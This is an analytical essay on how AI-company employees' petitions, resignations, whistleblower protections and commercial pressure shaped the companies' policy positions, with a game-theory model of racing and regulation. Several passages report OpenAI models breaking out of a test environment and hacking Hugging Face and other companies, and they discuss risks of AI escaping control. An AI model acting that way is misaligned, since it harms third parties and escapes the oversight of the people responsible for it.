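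A petition worked in 2018 and failed in 2026 for several reasons. The Maven petitioners were between 4% and 5% of Alphabet's workforce. The 580 who signed in 2026 were about 0.3%, and even the later total of around 1,000 was only 0.5%. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had never heard of the deal, because management had not announced it. A third of the 580 withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Refusing had also become far riskier for the company, since the government had just blacklisted Anthropic for it, and OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms.

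In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The company blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that records reviewed by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review was the reason, a few people with a formal role in the decision achieved more than hundreds of signatories did two months later.

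Some DeepMind staff are now seeking a formal role through a union. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of the effort (Computer Weekly), though this is weak evidence of what colleagues who had not joined think. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). The ballot would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people. Google says it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to decide.

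The organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind argues that a union could bargain only over conditions such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports that argument, because compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. The union could therefore win the ballot and still need Google's consent to bargain over military contracts.

These disputes show how much power employees have, but they are an imperfect test of how much safety beliefs matter. Many of the objectors feared how governments would use AI, rather than a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controlled. All the disputes also concerned Google's and OpenAI's own conduct, not what the companies asked legislators to do.

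### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest staff statement about policy, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In a few sentences, the signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together.

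They therefore asked the US government to back international work on tools, both technical and political, that would let people control how fast automated AI development goes. They did not say what the tools should be, who should control them or what should trigger their use.

The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses the difference between preparing to intervene and intervening, and *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the letter is not a call to stop. Some early coverage missed this. A CNN story, which ABC7 Los Angeles ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who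 had spoken to many signers, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

#### Who signed

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, has 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. All but 18 worked at four companies. That evening Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, estimated what share of staff had signed at three of them.

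| Employer | Signers at launch | Signers that evening | Staff on LinkedIn | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated |

The percentages are rough. LinkedIn's headcounts come from people's own profiles, so they include some people who have left and miss anyone without a profile. Trask counted the signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which could also pick up mentions in signers' comments. These errors are unlikely to explain the wide gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's true headcount were a fifth lower, its share would rise only to about 12%.

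The Google figure is much less reliable, because the signers came from all over Google, including its cloud business, while the denominator appears to cover only DeepMind. The signers were about 0.1% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees.

Anthropic's larger share of signers may mean that its staff worry more about AI, which would be expected if it hires people who share its mission. But Amodei and several co-founders also signed, so Anthropic's employees had the most encouragement to sign and the least to fear from doing so. At OpenAI, under 1% of staff signed the 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, while about 3% signed this statement. The increase does not prove that concern had grown, because the 2024 signers were contradicting their employer, whereas OpenAI endorsed the 2026 statement on the day it appeared.

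Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was conspicuously missing. Its staff may disagree with the statement, fear Elon Musk's reaction or not have heard from the organisers. In 2024 xAI's head of legal signed the SB 1047 letter two weeks after Musk had said that California should probably pass the bill. Musk did not voice similar support this time. There are too few cases to be confident, but they suggest that employees at a founder-controlled company speak up more readily when the founder already agrees with them.

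The list kept growing, to 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

#### The dispute over its wording

Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years, welcomed the statement as progress but accused the signers of understating the danger. They had begun by saying that AI could create a much better future, though "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers saying that a bridge could greatly improve commutes when some experts put its chance of collapse between 2% and 20% and others put it over 90%. He argued that any authority would close such a bridge at once.

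Soares also objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" is ambiguous. A member of the public might think of models that break out of a test and hack a company, while many of the signers were thinking of machines that replace humanity. He doubted that security measures and oversight, which the statement also mentions, would help much against a self-improving superintelligence. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research accelerates out of control.

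Mowshowitz agrees with much of this, including the proposed rewrite, but defends the decision not to use it. He argues that the word "stop" would have driven away many signers, and that the text could not have included much more without losing important ones. He thinks the ambiguity was deliberate. People can support preparing to slow AI down whether they fear extinction, cyberattacks or social upheaval, and whether they expect to need a slowdown next year or never.

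The signers' comments in akrolsmir's copy support his claim that they disagreed widely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather someone planned it properly than improvised it in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted America to keep its lead. At least some of them would probably not have signed if Soares's sentence had been included.

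Mowshowitz's defence is persuasive if the aim was to show that concern is widespread. But the statement's breadth made it easier for companies to endorse without changing the policies they ask for. Anthropic's leaked draft bill set no limit on the pace of development, and an employee who objected could not cite the July text, because nothing in it required such a limit.

#### Whether staff moved their companies

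More than a thousand employees signed the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The order of events suggests that the employees had not persuaded their employers.

Anthropic had already taken the position in its June paper, which it cited in its endorsement. Amodei signed as chief executive, along with several co-founders. Anthropic's employees may have influenced the June paper, but the July statement cannot have, because it came later.

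OpenAI is a better candidate because its public statements changed. In June it said that governments should decide the pace of AI, and it did not ask for tools to slow development. In its July endorsement, it wrote that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help build the means to do so. But the Hugging Face breach happened between the two statements. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman told journalists on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were among the first names on the list.

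The strongest sign that influence ran from the top down comes from Google and Meta. At launch, 253 of their employees had signed, including Meta's chief scientist and DeepMind's chief strategy officer, but reports from those days name only OpenAI and Anthropic as endorsing companies. If signatures were enough to change a company's position, Google or Meta should have shifted at least somewhat. Both endorsing companies had leaders who had already accepted the idea or had helped write the text.

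A company can also gain from letting its staff ask for something, because a request from a thousand engineers seems less self-serving than the same request from a company preparing to sell shares. The signatures are also weaker evidence about individual employees, since signing a statement that one's chief executive has signed takes little courage. The 267 who stayed anonymous evidently still saw some risk in signing, or valued their privacy.

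Employees may still have influence in private. Pachocki and Chen are researchers as well as executives, and they may have formed their views over years of conversations with the people they manage, which outsiders would not see. In the public cases so far, staff have changed contracts and other conduct, as at Google in 2018 and partly at OpenAI in March 2026, but nobody has shown that they reversed a company's position on a law.

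Staff may have more effect by addressing governments directly. One reader who sometimes talks to policymakers commented under Mowshowitz's article that such letters are very useful, because officials know they lack expertise and a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting. Legislators had already strengthened SB 1047's whistleblower protections after an employees' letter. The employees' July statement asked only for tools, but Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey cited it on 4 August and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

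## Departures over safety and what they change

Employees who have given up on persuading their company can leave. Leaving can alert outsiders to a problem, and former employees can criticise the company in public more freely. People who leave together can also start a rival company. But the company they leave loses people who would probably have objected to its next decision.

Albert Hirschman noticed that people can't escape some harms by leaving the organization that causes them. A researcher who thinks an employer might cause a global catastrophe, for example, is just as exposed to it after resigning. This gives the researcher an unusually strong reason either to stay and object or to leave and keep opposing the employer from outside. Hirschman was struck by how few American officials who opposed the Vietnam War had resigned in protest.

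In a 1987 article, "The People Make the Place", the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations attract, hire and keep similar people, so the staff who remain become a more uniform group over time. Suppose that 30 of the 100 researchers at a hypothetical company would object to a weak safety policy. If 15 of them resign, and their replacements are people who were not put off by the resignations and would not object, the company has half as many objectors even though nobody has changed their mind. If all 15 join the same rival, the difference between the two companies' views on safety grows further.

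### The split that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left the company in December 2020. About a dozen colleagues left around the same time, and several of them founded Anthropic with him in 2021. They cited governance concerns, according to ABC15. Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that the group had believed that more computing power would keep making models better, and that developers also needed to work on alignment or safety. On a podcast in 2024, he denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision.

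When OpenAI announced the departures, it said the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Anthropic has sold access to its models since 2023.

The departure of Amodei's group from OpenAI has had a clearer effect on policy positions than any other. In August 2024, Anthropic told California's governor that SB 1047 was probably worth having, while OpenAI told him to reject it. Anthropic would not have existed if the group had stayed at OpenAI. It is harder to say whether the split made the industry more favourable to regulation. If they had stayed, they might have persuaded OpenAI to ask for amendments instead of opposing the bill, or Sam Altman might have overruled them.

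### OpenAI's losses in 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of its computing power (Lawfare). Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, said nothing critical and called OpenAI's progress miraculous. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities until they reached a breaking point (Fortune (2024)). He also said his team had been struggling to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

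Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. In August he told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left. Not all of them shared his reasons. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, but said his reason for leaving was not a lack of support for that work at OpenAI.

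Kokotajlo's interview appeared five days after OpenAI sent its letter against SB 1047. The timing fits the theory that resignations had weakened opposition inside the company, but doesn't prove it. Nobody has shown that the people who left would have had any say in the letter.

In October Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for human-level AI, left to publish more freely and to work on policy independently. He wrote that no leading AI company, including OpenAI, was ready for human-level AI, and neither was the world. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. OpenAI split up his team, the second time in six months that it had lost both a team and its leader.

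Steven Adler, another safety researcher, left in November 2024 and explained why in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he was frightened by the pace of development and called the race towards human-level AI a very risky gamble.

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticised the company could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was likely to be worth millions of dollars. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whose findings Willison (2024) quotes, obtained the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to reveal that the agreement existed, and they could lose the equity for breaking it or refusing to sign it.

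Vox (2024) published Piper's report on 17 May. Altman confirmed the next day that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a clause on "potential equity cancellation" and said the company was changing it. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Piper then published company documents that granted such powers and bore his signature. Even if Altman signed them without reading every clause, that would be a serious lapse at a company whose charter promises to put humanity first.

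On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The promise remained in force where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in July 2024 that these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that it had begun removing them in June, shortly after the OpenAI story broke.

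Kokotajlo had refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Someone who cared mainly about money would almost certainly have signed and kept quiet, so his refusal is a costly signal, among the strongest from anyone in the industry. He eventually kept the shares, but he had decided before Piper's report, when he had every reason to think he would lose them. His refusal shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right about OpenAI.

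The agreements also make it hard to tell why people who left OpenAI before the summer of 2024 didn't complain. An employee who said a friendly farewell may have been satisfied, or may have had several million dollars at stake.

### "Right to Warn" and whistleblower law

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

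- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk;
- let staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

In their later *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that when a developer does something seriously unsafe, its employees will be the first to know.

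This letter, signed mostly by former employees, helped widen the whistleblower protection in SB 1047, and its influence on the bill is well documented. After the governor vetoed the bill, a narrower protection became law in SB 53 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter.

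The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered, and may leave out researchers who train models. It does not protect people who take their concerns to the public, so it does not meet the signers' fourth request. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it has not passed.

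A recent case shows how narrow the California protection is. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, attributes to *The Wall Street Journal* the allegation that they gave the information to an outside AI safety organisation. If they did, SB 53 probably would not protect them, whatever the information was, because an outside organisation is not one of the recipients the law lists. A company has legitimate reasons to guard its secrets, and outsiders cannot tell whether these researchers revealed a danger or merely broke a rule. Either way, OpenAI now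 has three fewer safety researchers, and those who remain know they could be dismissed for sharing information with outsiders.

### Former staff and OpenAI's restructuring

Former employees acted together again when OpenAI planned to free its business from its nonprofit's control. In April 2025, twelve of them, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Adler, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company's leaders had used that control to recruit staff who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Later that month, former employees joined Geoffrey Hinton, legal scholars and others in a public letter, "Not For Private Gain", which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

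When OpenAI gave up the plan on 5 May, it cited its talks with the two attorneys general and what it had heard from civic leaders. The former employees probably contributed, because they had addressed the officials who could block the plan and could describe from experience what OpenAI had promised its recruits. How much they contributed is unknown, since both attorneys general were already examining the plan, and Musk and many charities also opposed it. The former employees were trying to change who controlled OpenAI, not what it asked of governments.

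### The departures of 2026

Several of the year's best-known resignations had little to do with fear that AI could escape human control. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT, where users had shared so much about themselves in confidence (Tech Brew (2026)). Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware, left OpenAI in March over its Pentagon contract. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She called the issue a governance concern first and expressed "deep respect" for Altman, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. Early headlines called her the head of OpenAI's robotics division, which The Decoder (2026) later corrected.

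Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave broader reasons when he left on 9 February, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reports that he mentioned bioterrorism and constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but he was also concerned about crises unrelated to AI. He did not criticize any particular decision by Anthropic, so his letter is hard to use as evidence about the company.

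Some departures that look like protests may not be. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July as the company put its safety teams under a research executive. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports no complaint from him about safety. Money also explains a lot of movement between AI companies. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that January's staff departures from the start-up Thinking Machines had "more to do with money than otherwise".

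Two resignations in the autumn were plainly about catastrophic risk or how carefully companies work to prevent accidents. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote in a post that "[n]either company is acting responsibly" (Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, followed in early October. He argued in *The Atlantic* that trial and error no longer works as models grow more powerful, and that AI companies should copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He said trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). OpenAI replied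 that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. In the same week, it had shelved a new model that failed its safety tests.

#### Coxon's testimony

Coxon's post contains some of the best evidence that safety beliefs at AI companies are sincere. He wrote that the people building AI really think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He was accusing these people of recklessness, so he had no reason to exaggerate how sincere their fears were. He thought many at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

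An Anthropic researcher's resignation prompted two of the company's senior safety researchers, who kept their jobs, to say that they agreed with him about the danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less careful rivals. Their testimony supports the belief account's claim that safety beliefs exist inside AI companies, but weakens its claim that those beliefs shape the policies the companies support, because the beliefs had not made Anthropic stop racing.

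Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* reports that Coxon gave up shares and options two months before they were due to vest. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) says he was leaving the industry.

#### What followed in policy

More than 100 million people or accounts viewed Coxon's post within days, compared with 6.1 million views for Leike's and about a million for Sharma's. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the political reaction over the next 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

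Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was better than his predecessors'. By September most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so politicians who criticised AI had an audience that Leike had lacked in 2024. He also cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience is not evidence that he was right.

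By 15 September, chief executives of AI companies were calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). These calls followed Coxon's post, but the post may not have caused them. Anthropic had supported an option to slow down since June, and Amodei already wanted mandatory government vetting of the most advanced models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He gave other reasons for his new position, including the Hugging Face attack. The post may still have affected when he spoke or how many people listened.

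### Where the leavers went

| Who left | Next move |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020–21 | Founded Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman, OpenAI, August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
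| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies |
| Andrea Vallone, OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, under Leike |

Many of those who left OpenAI over safety went on to build AI elsewhere. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that top researchers weigh money, computing power, the company's prospects, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly when they choose an employer. Anthropic could offer all of these, so moving there is much weaker evidence of belief than Kokotajlo's refusal. Investors valued Anthropic at under $20 billion in early 2024 and at $965 billion two years later. Leike could not have foreseen that increase, but his move turned out to require no financial sacrifice.

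The moves also concentrated safety researchers at Anthropic. This may partly explain why Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the July statement on pacing. The concentration probably makes a careful policy easier to adopt at Anthropic, where the chief executive already says he wants one, and harder at OpenAI.

Kokotajlo and Brundage chose to influence governments from outside. Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Vice President J.D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, but no law resulted. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to hire outside auditors. Brundage had urged this, but so had many others, and SB 1047 had included yearly audits before he left OpenAI.

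### How much dissent resignations reveal

Resignations can make a company look more divided than it is, because satisfied employees don't make the news. If a tenth of OpenAI's roughly 10,500 staff left in a year (a hypothetical rate), about 1,000 people would go, and newspapers would write about the handful who published a warning. Lists of departures make the company look even more divided when they include everyone who worked on safety, whatever their reasons for leaving. 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), which summarises a *Business Insider* list of eight people who left OpenAI's safety teams, puts Leike's attack on the company beside Sutskever's compliments.

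The few safety staff who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 were a tiny share of its employees but a large share of those it employed to think about catastrophic risk. Those specialists could be wrong, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take such jobs. But they knew the most about how the company handled the risk, and many of them decided within a few months that they could do more good elsewhere.

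The number of resignations can also understate dissent. Some people leave quietly because they need a reference or have shares they cannot yet sell, and others stay because they think they can do more good inside. Hubinger and Marks shared Coxon's fears, but a count of resignations would not have included them.

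## How commercial pressure changed company positions

Samuel Marks, who shared Jacob Coxon's fears but stayed at Anthropic, blamed the race partly on commercial pressure. The same pressure can change what a company asks of governments, even if nobody inside it becomes less worried about AI.

### How the pressure works

A company that slows AI development loses customers and staff to rivals that don't. The July staff statement, "Pacing the Frontier", cited "intense competitive pressure". By September, AI executives were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Competition also gives a company a reason to oppose any law that its rivals can escape, because obeying it alone would put the company at the same disadvantage as slowing down alone.

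Companies that depend on outside capital have less room to slow down. Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's prospectus that the company had about $131 billion on hand in October but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It can pay that much only if its sales keep growing, so a law that held back its next model for a year could threaten its ability to meet those commitments as well as its profits. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks after Anthropic filed the prospectus, Dario Amodei asked lawmakers to limit recursive self-improvement. The two statements are compatible, since a limit on everyone would stop rivals from getting ahead that way, but Anthropic now has investors who bought shares because of the plan.

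Commercial pressure also affects who runs a company. A board that has approved hundreds of billions of dollars in spending is unlikely to appoint a chief executive who might decide not to build the next model. People who reject the business plan tend to leave or lose their posts, as Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did at OpenAI. These changes in leadership can shift the company's policy positions even if no individual changes their mind.

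Leaders who stay may come to believe what suits the company. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in "The Case for Motivated Reasoning" (1990) that people reach the conclusions they want only if they can find reasons that seem good enough to them. This implies that commercial pressure will distort a leader's judgment most where there is little evidence. There is now a lot of evidence that AI systems can be dangerous, but much less on whether companies could cope with fifty state laws, whether private auditors would be strict enough, or how reckless a rival is. A chief executive could therefore go on fearing a catastrophe while becoming more convinced that the cheapest remedy for the company is the best one.

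### A game between two companies

A simple game shows why a sincere leader might race while asking for a law against racing. Two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. Each leader cares about profit but also values every company that slows down, including their own, at *v* units of profit. The profits in the table are invented.

| What happens | Company's profit | Value to its leader | Value if *v* = 3 |
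|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both slow down | 8 | 8 + 2*v* | 14 |
| It races and the rival slows down | 14 | 14 + *v* | 17 |
| It slows down and the rival races | 2 | 2 + *v* | 5 |

If the rival races, racing is worth 10 to the leader and slowing down is worth 2 + *v*, so the leader races unless *v* is above 8. If the rival slows down, racing is worth 14 + *v* and slowing down is worth 8 + 2*v*, so the leader races unless *v* is above 6. A leader with *v* below 6 therefore races whatever the rival does. But if *v* is above 1, both leaders would prefer both companies slowing down (8 + 2*v*) to both racing (10).

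So leaders with *v* between 1 and 6 will race and also want an industry-wide rule that slows both companies. At *v* = 3, each leader gets 10 from racing and would get 14 under the rule.

Leaders who care more about safety have less need of a law to make them slow down. A leader with *v* between 6 and 8 will slow down if sure that the rival will too, so a promise that each company could check might be enough without a law. Only a leader with *v* above 8 would keep a unilateral commitment to slow down if the rival did not.

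Companies with *v* between 1 and 6 might also slow down without a law if they faced the same choice every year and could see what the other had done. They could agree to slow down, and each could threaten to race forever if the other cheated. At *v* = 3, a leader who cheats gains 3 in the first year (17 instead of 14) but loses 4 in every later year (10 instead of 14), so a reasonably patient leader would keep the agreement. The threat fails if cheating is hard to detect. It also fails if the first company to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can reverse, because the other company could not punish it later.

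A leader who cares only about profit (*v* = 0) would oppose the rule in this game because it cuts profit from 10 to 8. But real rules don't affect all companies equally. A rule that drove out a third competitor might raise one company's profit to 11, and its leader would then support the rule even without caring about safety.

A company may also support a rule to avoid worse ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviews the history of preemption and finds that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. If state laws were about to cut each company's profit from 10 to 7, even a leader with *v* = 0 would welcome a federal rule that replaced them and left profit at 8.

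Support for a rule is therefore evidence of belief only if the rule would cost the company something. In the game, a leader who supports a rule that cuts the company's profit from 10 to 6 must have a *v* above 2, because 6 + 2*v* must exceed 10. Outsiders seldom know what a company would earn with and without a law, but they can often tell whether a request would have cost it much.

### OpenAI from licensing to capability limits

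In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency that would license the most capable models. Within a week he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a proposal on superintelligence, calling for strict oversight of systems above a high threshold. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* reports that they did not want licences or audits below it. The Decoder quotes their warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". OpenAI was therefore seeking strict rules for systems that nobody had built yet and light ones for the products it was selling. It was also well ahead of its rivals, so it had little to lose from a licensing system.

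OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, and in 2025 it asked the federal government for lighter regulation than it had before. In March it asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal agencies. On 8 May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules and that he wanted one light federal framework. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

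The licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 would also have required approval in advance. Since then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that competed with OpenAI's at a much lower price, an administration hostile to AI regulation had taken office, and state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills. But the evidence of danger had also grown. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. If safety beliefs had been guiding its requests, OpenAI should have wanted licensing more than before. Altman may have sincerely thought that losing to China was the greater danger, but the retreat from licensing is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's record that commercial interests shaped the policies it supported.

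In 2025 OpenAI wanted a lenient federal rule to preempt state AI laws. Its case for preemption has some merit, because a company that trains one model for the whole country can't easily build it to fifty standards. But a strict federal rule would also solve that problem. Congress rejected limits on state AI laws twice that year because members of both parties opposed the limits, NOTUS reports.

In a 2023 proposal on superintelligence, OpenAI's leaders suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier AI could improve each year. The company returned to the idea of slowing down in November 2025, when its *AI progress and recommendations* said safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as recursive self-improvement came closer. OpenAI left that question open and did not ask governments for anything that would slow development.

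By June 2026 OpenAI was willing to accept binding rules. Khan (2026) goes through the company's federal blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI asked Congress to turn the common elements of state laws in California, New York and Illinois into a national law that would override the states, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Companies would have to submit models to a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before release and hire outside auditors every year. But the agency could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

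Khan's main objection is that the country could spend years with neither the state laws nor a working federal system. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the auditing industry barely exists. She also points out that the blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

Between Altman's testimony and the blueprint, states had started passing the laws OpenAI had wanted to prevent. A federal law modelled on these state laws would add some duties but protect OpenAI from stricter laws later, so a leader with *v* = 0 might well have written the same blueprint. Eight days later, Anthropic published a framework under which the government could block or reverse a release. The two companies had similar businesses, so in June the comparison favoured Anthropic.

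OpenAI changed its position again after an accident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies. A week after disclosing this, OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios, Altman told journalists on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials and thought it was "in everyone's interest". The breach gave an executive worried about safety new evidence of danger. It also exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and public anger, so even an executive who cared only about profit had reason to sound worried.

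In September the requests became more specific. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that regulators should make companies publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards on frontier AI.

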